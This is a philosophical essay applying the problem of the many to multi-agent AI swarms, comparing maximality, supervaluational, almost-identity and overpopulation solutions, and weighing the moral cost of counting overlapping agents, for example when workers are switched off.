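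Bystanders may seem to make no difference, because List and Pettit's conditions concern what a group can do, and the swarm still has its message board and task list when we consider it together with the neighbour's assistant.

Maximality alone doesn't solve the problem of the many. Francescotti takes maximality to exclude the sum of Tibbles the cat and a few hairs sprinkled on its head, because the sum has a cat, Tibbles, as a large part. But this assumes that Tibbles is the cat. If the sum were the cat, the same principle would exclude Tibbles. The version in terms of agents\* always selects the larger of two candidates, so we can count the swarm as an agent only by denying that the swarm plus the neighbour's assistant is an agent\*.

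Jones suggests how to do this for cats. A speck of dust on Tibbles's skin is not part of Tibbles, because a cat's parts must have certain causal and physical connections to its other parts, as well as spatial ones. A similar requirement for swarms would exclude the neighbour's assistant, which has no connection with the other members. But the user and the servers are connected to the swarm, because the user sets its goal and reads its report, and the servers run the model that every member depends on.

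We could exclude the servers with Lewis-Martin's requirement that an agent's processes sustain one another, since the swarm does nothing to keep the servers going. The user is harder to exclude, because the swarm works for the user and the user may answer the orchestrator's questions. A suitable condition for the running example is that every member except the orchestrator takes assignments from the orchestrator and posts results to the board. This excludes the user, who gives assignments but doesn't take them, and keeps a worker that is idle but ready. A swarm without an orchestrator would need a different condition.

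We shouldn't go further and require every member to be necessary. The running example needs only fifteen workers, so the only groups that couldn't lose a member are those with the orchestrator and exactly fifteen workers. There are 3,876 of these, and none contains another, so the rule would keep them all. A good membership condition therefore requires members to take part in the group's work, even if the group could succeed without them. Taking part can be a matter of degree, which brings back the borderline members that the rule was not designed to handle.

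### Largest or most agent-like

We could also choose the overlapping candidate with the most members, which is a different rule from choosing any candidate that no larger one contains. If one of the rival bidding swarms had an extra worker, choosing by size would exclude the smaller swarm merely because the two share a verifier. It also wouldn't decide between the 59,049 groups, which all have ten members.

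Another method is to score each candidate by how agent-like it is and keep a group only if it scores higher than every other candidate that overlaps with it. Integrated information theory uses a rule of this kind to identify conscious systems.

A scoring rule can exclude bystanders without a separate condition for membership. If the score reflects how closely the members work together, adding the neighbour's assistant to the swarm lowers it. But the rule may favour groups that are too small. Five workers who constantly read each other's findings may work together more closely than the whole swarm does, and the swarm would then not count as an agent. If single workers were also candidates, each might score higher still, because it keeps all its instructions and findings in one record and never has to wait for a message. The rule might then count twenty individual agents and no collective agent.

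Scores can also tie. In the thirty-agent example, we can turn any of the 59,049 groups into any other by swapping agents within their triples, without changing the pattern of contacts. Any score based only on that pattern is therefore the same for all the groups. If a group must score higher than all its rivals to be an agent, none of these groups is one, but if a tie is enough, they all may be.

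Choosing the largest candidate is better than using a score for a swarm of interchangeable workers, if we have already settled who can be a member. It doesn't need a measure of agency, which List and Pettit's conditions don't supply, and its answer doesn't change whenever a few workers become busy. A score would be more useful where there is no clear way to say who takes part.

### Sutton's objection

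Sutton argues that the maximality principle is false because it excludes things that clearly belong to a kind. Francescotti reports three of Sutton's examples:

- a mosaic tile that consists of a large central tile with a border of small ones;
- a heavy-duty coat made from a light coat and a heavy coat that zip together, with the heavy coat making up 95 per cent of the whole;
- an office file labelled "conference organizing" that contains only one file, a large one, because its owner has organised only one conference.

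The central tile, the heavy coat and the inner file are each a large part of another thing of the same kind, but they still count as a tile, a coat and a file. Defenders of maximality claim only that *many* everyday nouns are maximal, so they could treat these as exceptions. Sutton replies that it is arbitrary to exclude the surplus cats and rocks but not the surplus tiles and coats.

The philosopher Rory Madden has a similar example, a car with a built-in "mini-car" that can detach and drive away in an emergency. A swarm could have such a part too. Suppose seventeen of its twenty agents have their own orchestrator, message board and goal, and can carry on alone if they lose contact with the other three. Under the simple rule, the seventeen are not an agent, because the twenty are a larger agent\*. That seems wrong, just as it would be wrong to say that Prussia was not an agent within the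 German Empire.

One response is to exclude only parts that make up nearly all of the whole. Francescotti objects that we would then have to count Tibbles without the tail as a second cat, and a car without its four doors as a second car. In the running example, if we excluded only the groups that lack one worker, 5,016 other groups would count as agents alongside the swarm. Sider's condition avoids this, because each group that lacks two workers is part of a slightly larger agent\* that lacks only one. But it also excludes the heavy coat, which is part of a slightly larger coat\* made up of the heavy coat and a scrap of the light one.

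Jones doubts that such examples refute maximality. He discusses Richard Sharvy's example of a table made of two smaller tables pushed together. Asked how many tables there are, we can answer "one" or "two", but we can't simply answer "three". Likewise, a person in the heavy-duty coat is wearing one coat or two, but not three. This is a good reply about tables and coats, but it is less convincing about agents. A historian of the German Empire might count both Prussia and the empire among the agents that made policy. Jones also finds it hard to think of counterexamples that are not artefacts, but this is little help with swarms, which are artefacts.

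The best reply is to change the test for disqualifying a part. Francescotti proposes that when two overlapping things both function as members of some kind, one is excluded if it has all its features of that kind solely because the other has such features. The car minus its doors adds nothing to what the car does, so it is not a second car. The mini-car does count as a second car, because it can detach and drive away, and we can describe everything the whole car does as a car without mentioning this ability. The heavy coat also has a use of its own.

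For swarms, Francescotti's principle comes close to the rule that excludes a group if it has the same goals and decisions as a larger one. It excludes the nineteen agents other than worker 7 but keeps the seventeen with their own goal and orchestrator. The principle also explains why the excluded groups don't count as further agents. It is hard to see why being a large part of an agent should by itself disqualify a group, but if a group's agency is nothing over and above another group's, we have a reason not to count it again.

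The principle is less clear about abilities. The nineteen can carry on without worker 7, and this could count as an ability of their own, like the mini-car's. Francescotti considers the same worry about the car without its doors, and answers that the car's ability to transport people already includes its ability to do so with parts missing. Similarly, we can say that the swarm's ability to survive the loss of worker 7 is the ability of the other nineteen to carry on. But by that reasoning, the heavy-duty coat's abilities might include keeping someone warm after the light layer has been unzipped, and then the heavy coat that remains would not count as a coat. The difference seems to be that someone designed the heavy coat to be worn alone. For a swarm, we would have to ask whether a group has its own task or plan, not just whether it could manage without the others.

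The principle also doesn't always favour the larger group. The swarm plus the neighbour's assistant can deliver a report only because the swarm can, so the principle excludes the larger group. It doesn't exclude idle workers. If two workers do nothing all day, the twenty deliver their report only because the other eighteen do, but the idle two are ready to take assignments, so the twenty can handle more work than the eighteen could. The neighbour's assistant adds nothing to what the swarm can do.

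## Can many overlapping candidates be counted as one?

A maximality rule lowers the number of agents by setting a condition that most candidates fail. Other replies rely on how we use words and numbers. Lewis described two ways to get a single cat from the many cat-like things on the mat. We can say that only one of them is a cat, although nothing settles which one. Or we can say that they are all cats but overlap so much that we may count them as one. He thought both replies succeed and work best together. His examples are cats, houses and roads, so applying his replies to swarms goes beyond what he claimed.

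### Precisifications and supervaluation

"Heap" clearly applies to a tonne of sand and not to three grains, but for some piles in between it is unclear whether the word applies. Lewis thinks that such vagueness is indecision about meaning. The way people use the word rules out many possible meanings but leaves a range open, because nobody has had any reason to choose between them.

A precisification is one permissible way of making a vague word exact. One precisification of "heap" might require 500 grains and another 501. A precisification must agree with ordinary usage about clear cases. It must also respect connections between unclear cases, which philosophers call penumbral connections. If two unclear piles have the same shape, for example, no precisification may count the smaller as a heap but not the larger.

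Supervaluation, a method Lewis took from Bas van Fraassen, checks a sentence against every precisification. A sentence is super-true if it is true on all of them and super-false if it is false on all of them. If it is true on some and false on others, it is neither. Suppose someone says that a famous architect designed Fred's house but hasn't considered whether the house includes the attached garage. If the architect designed both, the sentence is true either way, so the speaker can assert it without deciding. A sentence about the floor area of Fred's house might be true if the garage is included and false if it isn't.

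On each precisification, "cat" applies to exactly one candidate on the mat, and "Tibbles" names that candidate. "There is one cat on the mat" and "Tibbles is a cat" are therefore both super-true. But for any particular candidate, "This is a cat" is true on some precisifications and false on others. So it is super-true that something on the mat is a cat, but it is not super-true of any particular thing there that it is a cat. Lewis admits that this is peculiar and compares it to owing someone a horse without owing them any particular horse.

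### The eight rival wholes

This method suits the swarm with three doubtful members: the other firm's search agent, the reviewer and the leftover agent. If every way of including or excluding them is permissible, "the swarm" has eight precisifications, one for each rival whole.

| Sentence | True on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There is exactly one swarm | 8 of 8 | Super-true |
| Worker 7 belongs to the swarm | 8 of 8 | Super-true |
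| The reviewer belongs to the swarm | 4 of 8 | Neither |
| The swarm has 21 members | 3 of 8 | Neither |
| The swarm has 24 members | 0 of 8 | Super-false |

Penumbral connections may rule out some of the combinations. Suppose the reviewer has a better claim to membership than the leftover agent in every respect that matters. This rules out the two wholes that include the leftover agent but not the reviewer, leaving six of the eight. It is then super-true that if the leftover agent belongs to the swarm, so does the reviewer, although neither agent definitely belongs.

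These results seem right. An engineer can say that one swarm is running without deciding who belongs to it. If a court needs to know whether the search agent's owner supplied a member of the swarm, the method implies that existing usage doesn't settle this and the court has to draw a line itself.

The method doesn't work for the 5,036 groups that contain the orchestrator and at least fifteen workers. If each of them were a precisification of "the swarm", "worker 7 belongs to the swarm" would be true on 4,048 of them (about 80 per cent) and false on the rest, so it would be neither true nor false. The same would hold for every other worker, so only the orchestrator would definitely belong, even though all nineteen workers clearly do.

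### Why each precisification selects only one

Lewis needs a reason why each precisification applies "cat" to only one candidate. He answers that something can be very cat-like without being a cat if it is slightly less than a whole cat, slightly more than one, or both. Sider argues that this makes the solution depend on maximality. Lewis has to treat his answer as something like a truth about the concept of a cat, which holds on every precisification. And if something slightly less than a whole cat is never a cat, then being a cat is maximal. Supervaluation is therefore not an alternative to maximality.

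Sider adds that Lewis's answer presupposes more than maximality, because it also excludes things that are slightly more than a cat. The eight wholes show why Lewis needs this extra condition. In 19 of their 28 pairs, one whole contains the other. In the remaining nine, each whole includes an agent that the other lacks, as with the twenty plus the reviewer and the twenty plus the search agent, so a rule against large parts does not apply to them.

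For swarms, it seems best to let each precisification specify who takes part in the work, and then use maximality to pick out the largest group of participants that can act as an agent. If a precisification includes the search agent but neither of the other doubtful members, the group of twenty-one is the agent and its large parts are not. Every precisification therefore has exactly one agent. The group of twenty-three also doesn't automatically count as the agent, because it is a candidate only on the precisification that includes all three doubtful members.

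Anyone who denies that agency is maximal can't use supervaluation to get a count of one, because supervaluation doesn't remove the smaller groups within each whole.

### Objections to the supervaluational solution

Lewis discusses an objection he credits to Saul Kripke. If it is super-true that exactly one candidate is a cat, then it is super-false that all the candidates have an equal claim to be one. But the puzzle starts from their equal claims, so the method seems to prevent us from stating the problem it was meant to solve. Lewis replies that the method is only a default, which we suspend when it would make nonsense of what someone is trying to say. Jones disagrees, arguing that Lewis stops us from expressing the puzzle instead of solving it.

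Jones also argues that the solution doesn't extend to things that refer to themselves. Cats don't refer to themselves, but a swarm might write "I have finished the report". If "I" refers to whoever uses it, and all the candidates wrote the sentence, each seems to have referred to itself, and our indecision about the word "swarm" doesn't explain why there was only one author.

López de Sa (2014), in *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many*, raises two further objections. He accepts that vagueness is indecision about meaning, but thinks that the precisifications Lewis needs are not permissible. One objection is that they violate the plausible principle that anything very similar to a paradigm case of a cat, in the respects that matter for being a cat, is also a cat. Each precisification chooses one candidate and rejects others that differ from it only slightly.

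López de Sa's other objection is that there would be no clear cats. He imagines a series that starts with Tibbles and ends with a robot pet called Tama, in which each animal has one more artificial organ than the last. We would expect Tibbles to be a clear case of a cat and the animals in the middle to be unclear cases. But every candidate for being Tibbles is excluded by some precisification, so nothing at the start of the series is definitely a cat. He concedes that neither objection is conclusive, because someone may be able to explain these intuitions away.

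The similarity objection is weaker for a small swarm, where adding one member is more than a minute change. The objection about clear cases is more serious. A regulator who wants to license a particular group gets little help from knowing that there is definitely one agent if no group is definitely that agent.

Weatherson (2003), in *Many Many Problems*, answers several other objections, including one from Stephen Schiffer about reports of what people say. Alice points and says that she and Harold first danced the rumba there. Later, Bob points the same way and says that Alice said they first danced it there. Many exact places are candidates for what "there" means, and Bob's report has to be true on every precisification, so it seems Alice must have made a claim about every one of those places, which she didn't. Weatherson replies that a precisification assigns meanings to everyone's words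 at once. On each one, Alice's "there" and Bob's "there" refer to the same place, so Bob's report is true on all of them.

Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin raise a similar problem about belief. Suppose Ralph believes that Kilimanjaro is within sight of the equator, and suppose an atom called Sparky lies near its base. Nothing about Ralph or his surroundings makes his belief about the mountain that includes Sparky rather than the one that doesn't. Weatherson applies precisifications to beliefs as well as words. He explains why the two match using Lewis's idea that some meanings are more natural than others. When our usage fits several meanings, a word takes the most natural one. Vagueness arises when no candidate is the most natural, and each precisification breaks the tie in the same way for words and beliefs. Weatherson concedes that Ralph has no belief with one exact mountain as part of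 its content.

This helps with swarms because people refer to them in contracts, logs and testimony. If a witness says that the user told the swarm to stop, the report can be true even if neither the witness nor the user had decided whether the reviewer belonged to the swarm.

Neil McKinnon's objection concerns an exhibition of 2,547 coins, each with millions of candidates. If each precisification must select candidates on principle, there seem to be too few precisifications to account for all the vagueness. If the selection can be arbitrary, it violates the idea that a principled difference always separates a coin from something that isn't one. Weatherson replies that no principled *intrinsic* difference separates coins from other things. A Boston subway token looks more like an American penny than a seven-sided British 20p piece does, but it isn't a coin, because its makers had a different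 purpose. If differences of purpose count, each precisification can follow the principle that the coin is the object its maker intended people to use as a coin, though which candidate this is varies between precisifications.

Swarms are also made for a purpose, so the same reply is available. But that reply doesn't settle whether the reviewer belongs to the swarm, because the user's intention is as vague on this point as the word "swarm". Weatherson also suggests that if two coins in the exhibition were duplicates, permissible precisifications would have to treat them alike. Suppose a company runs two identical swarms, each with three doubtful members. There would be 64 combinations if the swarms could be treated independently, but only eight if matching members must be treated alike. In the second case, "The two swarms have equally many members" would be super-true.

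The last objection, from Roy Sorensen, is about names. In his example, explorers call the two branches of a river Sumo and Wilt, and it is unclear which is the tributary. Someone introduces "Acme" as a name for the tributary. If a name's meaning is just the thing it names, "Acme" already means one branch, and a precisification on which it names the other would change its meaning. Weatherson accepts that some precisifications change meanings. He then has to explain why truth on all of them matters, and his answer is mainly that the method gives the right results.

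Weatherson doesn't think supervaluationism is quite true, but he defends it because his replies would also help any theory that keeps classical logic and locates vagueness in representations. His replies are good, but they don't help against Sider's argument. Weatherson says that something is a coin if and only if it is a coin\* that doesn't overlap excessively with a coin, so he too needs a condition about surrounding things to get one coin.

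### Almost identical cats

Lewis's other solution accepts that all the candidates are cats. Following David Armstrong, he treats identity and complete separateness as the ends of a scale. Conjoined twins who share only a finger are close to the separate end, and two cat-candidates that differ by a few hairs are close to the identical end. "There is one cat on the mat" normally means that there is a cat on the mat and every cat on the mat is identical to it. If we replace "identical" with "almost identical", the sentence is true, and Lewis thinks this is good enough for most purposes.

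We sometimes count this way. Lewis imagines an infirm man who asks how many roads he must cross to reach his destination. If two roads have merged where he crosses, "one" is a helpful and correct answer.

Hawley, in *Almost Identical, Almost Innocent*, distinguishes two ways of understanding Lewis's claim. "There is one cat" may be false but acceptable to say in everyday contexts, or it may be true in everyday contexts and false in stricter ones. The difference could matter in court, where a witness's testimony that one agent was present would be a harmless falsehood on the first reading but could be true on the second, depending on how strictly the court was counting.

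Lewis did not rely on almost-identity alone. Fred's house with the garage and his house without it are not almost identical, but Fred doesn't own two houses. There is also a problem with sentences about doubtful parts, such as "The swarm includes the reviewer," which should be neither true nor false. If all eight wholes are swarms and we count them loosely, the sentence could mean that some whole almost identical to all the others includes the reviewer, which is true, or that every whole does, which is false. Lewis uses supervaluation to explain why such sentences have no definite answer.

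### How much do the groups overlap?

To apply almost-identity to swarms, we need a measure of overlap. A simple one is the number of members two groups share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them.

| Pair of groups | In common | In either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole swarm and a group lacking one worker | 19 | 20 | 95% |
| Two groups that each lack a different worker | 18 | 20 | 90% |
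| The smallest and largest of the eight wholes | 20 | 23 | 87% |
| The whole swarm and a group lacking four workers | 16 | 20 | 80% |
| Two groups that each lack a different four workers | 12 | 20 | 60% |

Almost-identity works fairly well for the eight wholes, because any two of them overlap by at least 87 per cent. It works much less well for the 5,036 groups, because almost-identity, unlike identity, is not transitive. A can be almost identical to B, and B to C, without A being almost identical to C.

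For example, we can start with the sixteen agents left when we omit workers 1 to 4, add those four workers one at a time, and then remove workers 5 to 8 one at a time. The groups before and after each of these eight steps overlap by at least 94 per cent, but the first and last groups overlap by only 60 per cent. Lewis points out that enough steps of this kind can lead from one thing to another with nothing in common with it. He hopes that the relation is transitive among the actual candidates for being a cat, but he doesn't think this is guaranteed.

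Loose counting can give conflicting answers when almost-identity is not transitive. Suppose that two groups are almost identical if they overlap by at least 80 per cent. The whole swarm is then almost identical to every one of the 5,036 groups, so Lewis's formula implies that there is one agent. But any two of the four groups that lack workers 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16 respectively overlap by only 60 per cent. No two of these groups are almost identical, so there are also at least four agents.

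Changing the threshold doesn't help much. At 60 per cent, every pair passes and there is clearly one agent, but it is a stretch to call two groups almost identical when two-fifths of their combined members are not in both. At 95 per cent, the whole swarm is almost identical to the nineteen groups that lack one worker, but not to the other 5,016.

Intransitivity is much less of a problem for a shedding cat than for a small swarm. Suppose the loose hairs make up a thousandth of the cat's matter. Any two candidates then share at least 99.9 per cent of their matter, however many steps separate them, so they all count as one cat under any sensible threshold. In a swarm of twenty, each worker is 5 per cent of the membership, so a few changes are enough to produce a clearly different group.

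Overlap also depends on how many members a collective can spare. In a swarm with an orchestrator and 300 subagents, two groups that each lack a different four subagents overlap by 97 per cent. If the swarm could spare sixty subagents, two groups that each lacked a different sixty would overlap by only 60 per cent. A cat would cause similar trouble if we counted everything that would be a cat on its own, such as the cat without its tail or without a leg. Almost-identity therefore works best when the candidates differ only in doubtful parts, and worst when the whole could lose many parts and still leave a candidate.

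Hawley points out that the proportion of shared parts can also be misleading when parts differ in size. Two things may share all but one of their basic parts and still look very different if the remaining part is large. Similarly, the orchestrator is only 5 per cent of the swarm's members, but the swarm can't do without it. A worker that holds most of the swarm's findings would also matter more than its share of the membership suggests.

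Sider objects that house-minus doesn't seem to be a house even when we aren't counting. Loose counting doesn't explain this intuition, whatever threshold it uses. The objection is strong for words like "house" and "company" but weaker for "agent", about which people have fewer firm intuitions. Sider also notes that when a house has a large extension, the original part may not be almost identical to the whole, even though it would be a house on its own. A swarm of twenty that began as a working swarm of sixteen is a similar case.

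### Counting by overlap and by function

López de Sa thinks that almost-identity can solve the problem without supervaluation. In his view, it explains why there seems to be just one cat, using a way of counting that we have independent reason to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he relies on another of Lewis's examples, in which we count only things that don't overlap. If we draw both diagonals of a square, we get four small triangles and four larger ones, each made of two small ones. According to Lewis, someone who answers "four" means that there are four triangles that don't overlap one another, and that every triangle overlaps at least one of them.

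This method needs no threshold, and it gives the right answer in the running example. All 5,036 groups include the orchestrator, so no two of them are completely separate, and there is exactly one agent. But the method doesn't always give a unique number. The two large triangles on either side of a diagonal don't overlap, and every triangle overlaps at least one of them, so by this method there are exactly two triangles. The method also counts the two rival bidding swarms as one agent only because they share a verifier.

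C. S. Sutton's version avoids the mistake about the bidders. She holds that we avoid counting things separately when they overlap substantially, and that what matters is their function, not how much material they share. The rival bidders have different functions, so they count as two. Two orchestrators that use the same eighteen workers for unrelated tasks also form two agents, although the groups overlap by 90 per cent. Both answers are right, but they come from comparing what the groups do, much as in a maximality rule that excludes only groups with the same goals and decisions.

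The philosopher David Liebesman has argued, in "We Do Not Count by Identity" (2015), that we never count by identity. He relies partly on fractions. If two whole oranges and half of another are on a table, we say that there are two and a half oranges, but counting by identity would give two or three, depending on whether the half is an orange. *Counting by Identity* (2016) replies that his argument from sentences about measurement fails, partly because those sentences have no reading on which they count things, and uses the same evidence against his argument from fractions. This dispute has little bearing on swarms, because even if we don't count half-oranges by identity, it doesn't follow that overlapping groups of nineteen and twenty agents count as one group.

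Liebesman's later proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is more useful here. He argues that what a noun applies to depends on context, and that we usually interpret nouns in a way that excludes overlapping things. Yves Klein's painting *Blue Monochrome* has one colour, although it is both blue and ultramarine. But when we say that every shade of a colour is a colour, we include both. Similarly, someone who asks how many agents are working on a report might accept "twenty" or "one" but would find "twenty-one" odd. A philosopher who says that there are thousands of agents is using the word more broadly, and need not disagree with either answer. The proposal explains why each count sounds right in its own context. It doesn't settle which group "agent" applies to when the answer is "one", so we would still need maximality to favour the group of twenty over a group of nineteen within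 it.

### Relative identity and constitution

On Geach's view, the nineteen and the twenty would be different groups but the same agent. Lewis agrees that we sometimes talk like this. Monday's and Tuesday's copies of the Melbourne *Age*, for example, are the same newspaper but different issues. He doubts that this helps with cats, because he is no surer whether two candidates are the same cat than whether they are the same lump of tissue. "Same agent" may be clearer, since we could say that groups are the same agent when they share their goals and decisions. Unlike almost-identity, this relation is transitive, and it lowers the count to one. One objection is that the same agent can't both include and lack worker 7. Geach's defenders answer that things can be the same agent without sharing all their properties, which many philosophers cannot accept.

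Another view is that a collective agent is constituted by its members but not identical to their sum, because it can survive the loss of worker 7 and the sum can't. E. J. Lowe and Mark Johnston defend a view like this about ordinary objects. Lewis objects that the lumps of matter that constitute a cat also purr, so we would have 1,002 cats instead of 1,001. Lowe replies that a purring lump need not be a cat, because being a cat may depend on a thing's history and surroundings. Even if he is right, each of the 5,036 groups might constitute a separate agent, so constitution alone doesn't lower the count. Jones adds that several different portions of matter can constitute one object at once, just as two different groups of people can surround the same building. On that view, all 5,036 groups can constitute a single agent.

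## What would it cost to accept that all the candidates are agents?

The simplest response to the overcounting argument is to accept that the running example contains 5,036 collective agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the overpopulation solution and describes it as unpopular, with a few defenders, including J. Robert G. Williams. It needs no threshold for almost-identity and no explanation of why nineteen agents stop being a collective agent when a twentieth joins them. It also fits ordinary speech fairly well. Someone who says "there's no beer" usually means there is none in the house, and someone who says that one agent wrote the report may similarly be ignoring the other overlapping groups.

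Accepting that all the candidates are agents would create mostly moral problems. If agents have interests, rights or responsibilities, then there would be thousands of times more of these than we thought. The arguments about swarms below adapt ones that philosophers have made about persons.

### Merricks's haircut

Suppose many conscious beings are sitting in Merricks's chair and thinking his thoughts. Some include a particular hair and others don't, so a haircut would end some of them. Merricks argues that these beings would be just like him in every way that matters morally, so planning a haircut would be like planning a murder. It might also be like planning a suicide, because he can't know beforehand that he will survive it. And if countless beings wear his wedding ring while countless others wear his wife's, the couple are "unwitting swingers". Merricks thinks anyone who finds these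 worries silly isn't taking seriously the idea that so many beings like us are there.

Merricks's argument assumes that a being with the hair could not survive without it. A defender of overpopulation could deny this, since people survive haircuts. On Lewis's view that things have temporal parts, a being that had the hair and a being that never did could share all their stages after the hair is lost. But if the beings are sums, it is natural to think they have their parts essentially, because different parts make a different sum. The argument is strongest against someone who holds this view.

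Even then, it is unclear whether the haircut does any harm. A person's death stops a stream of experience, but when a haircut ends one of the beings in the chair, the remaining beings still have every thought it would have had. Merricks could reply that this is no comfort to the being that ends, just as we would not be comforted to learn that an exact copy of us will live on. But a copy has its own experiences. If Sider is right that the overlapping beings share a brain and think the same thoughts, the being that ends had no thoughts that the others did not also have.

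### Switching off one worker

Worker 7 in the swarm is like the hair. A candidate that includes it must also include at least fourteen of the other eighteen workers, and there are 4,048 such groups. If a group can't survive a change of members, switching worker 7 off ends 4,048 agents and leaves 988. The engineer could then switch off more workers, one at a time.

| Worker switched off | Agents that end | Agents left |
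|---|---|---|
| First | 4,048 | 988 |
| Second | 834 | 154 |
| Third | 137 | 17 |
| Fourth | 16 | 1 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 |

If it is equally bad to end any of these agents, the first shutdown is 4,048 times as bad as the fifth. But the first leaves the swarm able to do everything it did before, while the fifth stops it from functioning as a collective agent. Counting the agents that end therefore gives the wrong answer about which shutdown is worse.

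It is also hard to find anything bad that happened 4,048 times. One process stopped, but the message board, the plan and the goal are all still there. Each of the 4,048 groups had the goal of delivering the report to the user, and the other nineteen agents will still deliver it. If worker 7 can be harmed, the engineer harmed it once. For there to be thousands of further harms, each group would need an interest in its own survival that is separate from its interest in the task, and nothing in the swarm's records corresponds to such an interest. Even if the board contained an instruction to keep the swarm running, it would be one instruction, and the nineteen agents would still be following it.

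We could instead deny that membership is essential, as List and Pettit do when they require that a group agent be able to survive changes in its members. Of the 4,048 groups, 988 have more than sixteen members and could continue without worker 7. Each would then have the same members as one of the 988 groups that never included worker 7. The other 3,060 have exactly sixteen members and would need a replacement. But nobody assigns replacements to these groups, so nothing determines whether the group with workers 1 to 15 has replaced worker 7 with worker 16, replaced it with worker 17, or ceased to exist. It would be strange if thousands of lives depended on a question with no answer.

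### Personites

Candidates can also overlap in time. The philosopher Mark Johnston uses the word "personite" for something very like a person that lasts for only part of a person's life, such as the part of you that began on your tenth birthday and ended last Tuesday. If people have earlier and later stages as parts, and any run of stages makes up an object, then there are countless personites. A personite could be just like a whole person who lived a shorter life. So if a thing's moral status depends only on what it is like in itself, personites seem to have the same status as people.

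This makes trouble for ordinary decisions. Suppose someone spends a miserable year training for a career that she will enjoy. The personites that end with the training have the misery and none of the enjoyment, and those that began after she made the decision never agreed to it. Likewise, if a court punishes her for a crime she committed twenty years ago, it also punishes personites that did not exist then. *The Problem of Too Many Mental Tokens Reconsidered* lists investment in one's future, punishment, moral responsibility and the calculation of utility as the areas in which recent authors, including Eric Olson and Johnston, have found serious difficulties for views with too many thinkers.

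One reply is that only the longest-lasting candidate has moral status. But whether a candidate is the longest-lasting depends on whether the person lives on, as it did for the one-year stage in Williams's example. It would be odd for the person's survival to deprive a candidate of moral status it would otherwise have had.

Alex Kaiserman argues that the problem arises only if a person is the whole extended series of stages. On a rival view, a person is a single momentary stage, which was once a child because an earlier stage connected to it was a child. If so, nothing that lasts for years is strictly a person, and a personite has no special claim to be treated like one.

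Another reply is that our moral principles developed among beings who always came with personites, so we should read "don't make someone suffer for nothing" as a principle about whole lives. Johnston thinks this is unfair to the personites. He has a point, because the reply explains how we came to ignore them but doesn't show that we were right to do so.

The swarm's version of the problem is easier to answer. Suppose the swarm spends the first two hours of a ten-hour run building an index that speeds up the rest. The two-hour stage does all the indexing and ends before the report is written. But its only goal was to get the report written, and the index helped achieve that. A trainee's personites are in a worse position, because they wanted to enjoy the career themselves and someone else enjoys it.

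### Unger's overlapping choosers

Unger doesn't mind having billions of digestive systems that differ by an electron here or there. He thinks saying there are also billions of digestions is little more than a choice of words. He finds it much harder to believe that billions of individuals are tasting his chocolate, each with its own experience. If they were, then when he talks to someone across a table, billions of speakers would be telling their innermost thoughts to billions of listeners.

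Unger thinks it would be even worse if the many beings all made choices. Suppose he is about to picture a horse, a cat or a dog, and has no strong preference. If billions of people are in his situation and each makes a real choice, he reasons, their choices must be independent, so we would expect many millions to picture each animal. It would be an astounding coincidence if they all pictured a cat. Now suppose he writes down which animal he is picturing, and he writes "dog". Millions of people who chose the horse share the same hand, so we need to explain why the ones who chose the dog got to write the word. Unger considers the idea that they won a vote, and rejects it as absurd.

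The weak point in Unger's argument is the claim that the choices must be independent. Two strangers choose independently because separate processes in separate brains produce their choices. Unger's billions share nearly all of one brain, so if a choice is a process in the brain, we should expect a single process and a single choice of animal. Unger does not think that a free choice is just a physical process. He takes the problem to favour the view that each of us is a non-physical mind, although he admits that he can't yet believe this. People who think that brains make choices have little reason to accept that the choices must be independent.

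Hud Hudson raises a related problem about freedom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia reports. When Charlie raises her arm, the millions of people who overlap her must raise theirs too. Normally, if one person can't act without another doing the same, we would say that at most one of them is free, because we suspect that one is controlling the other or that something else is controlling both. But in Charlie's case there is only one arm and one decision to raise it, so none of the overlapping people is forcing the others.

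This is easier to see in the swarm because its decisions are logged. When the orchestrator adds a task to the list, all 5,036 groups decide to do it, and the log has one entry. No group has its own procedure that could have produced a different decision. Unger's problem would arise for swarms only if the groups could disagree about what to do, and in the running example they can't.

### Simon's hard problem of the many

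In "The Hard Problem of the Many" (2017), Jonathan Simon argues that overlapping subjects of experience would have unacceptable moral consequences. In one of his examples, which Segal describes in *Materialism and Mental Manyism*, two patients equally need the one kidney we have to give. The patient with the larger surface area has more borderline particles, and so contains more candidates for being a conscious human. If all the candidates are conscious, we should give that patient the kidney, because we would save more conscious beings.

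In Segal's other cases, someone considering donating a kidney would have to weigh the discomfort and risk as if millions of other people would share them, and someone considering a bungee jump would have to treat it as something that would thrill millions but might also kill them. Segal acknowledges that the donor would also save millions, but doesn't think this makes the view any more credible. The numbers partly cancel out in the donor's case. The kidney with two possible recipients is a harder case because the numbers differ and don't cancel out.

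Philosophers who can tolerate overlapping clouds often still treat overlapping minds as absurd. In *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds*, Roelofs (2024) considers metaphysical, phenomenological and moral arguments for treating the two cases differently, and concludes that they all fail. Roelofs doesn't claim that the many minds exist, only that we can't reject a theory merely because it implies that they do.

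According to Segal, Roelofs answers the kidney case by arguing that the principle that we should relieve the pain of as many experiencers as possible is true only if we count almost identical experiencers as one, so that each patient counts once. Roelofs also points out that we have never had to choose in everyday morality between this way of counting and counting by strict identity, because we assume that they give the same answer. Segal replies that counting by strict identity is overwhelmingly plausible as soon as someone raises the question.

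The absurd conclusion follows only if there are many subjects *and* we should count each of them separately. Segal rejects the first claim, and Roelofs the second. Segal's intuition that we should count each subject separately is strong, but all the cases we have learned from involve people who don't overlap, so it is weak evidence about people who do. The absurdity of choosing patients by surface area is at least as good a reason to doubt it.

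The first claim is easier to accept for swarms than for persons. By simple arithmetic, 5,036 groups are able to do the job, and nobody has to believe that any of them has experiences. We can also avoid calling them all agents. Segal argues that vagueness can't reduce the number of conscious beings, partly because consciousness has no borderline cases. But agency does have borderline cases. A real swarm that gradually loses workers may reach a point where it is unclear whether it is still an agent.

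### One shared state or many?

Almost-identity works poorly for counting in small swarms, where two candidates may overlap by only 60 per cent. A better rule is to count each shared state or act once, however many candidates share it. This rule needs no threshold, but it assumes that the candidates share one state rather than each having their own.

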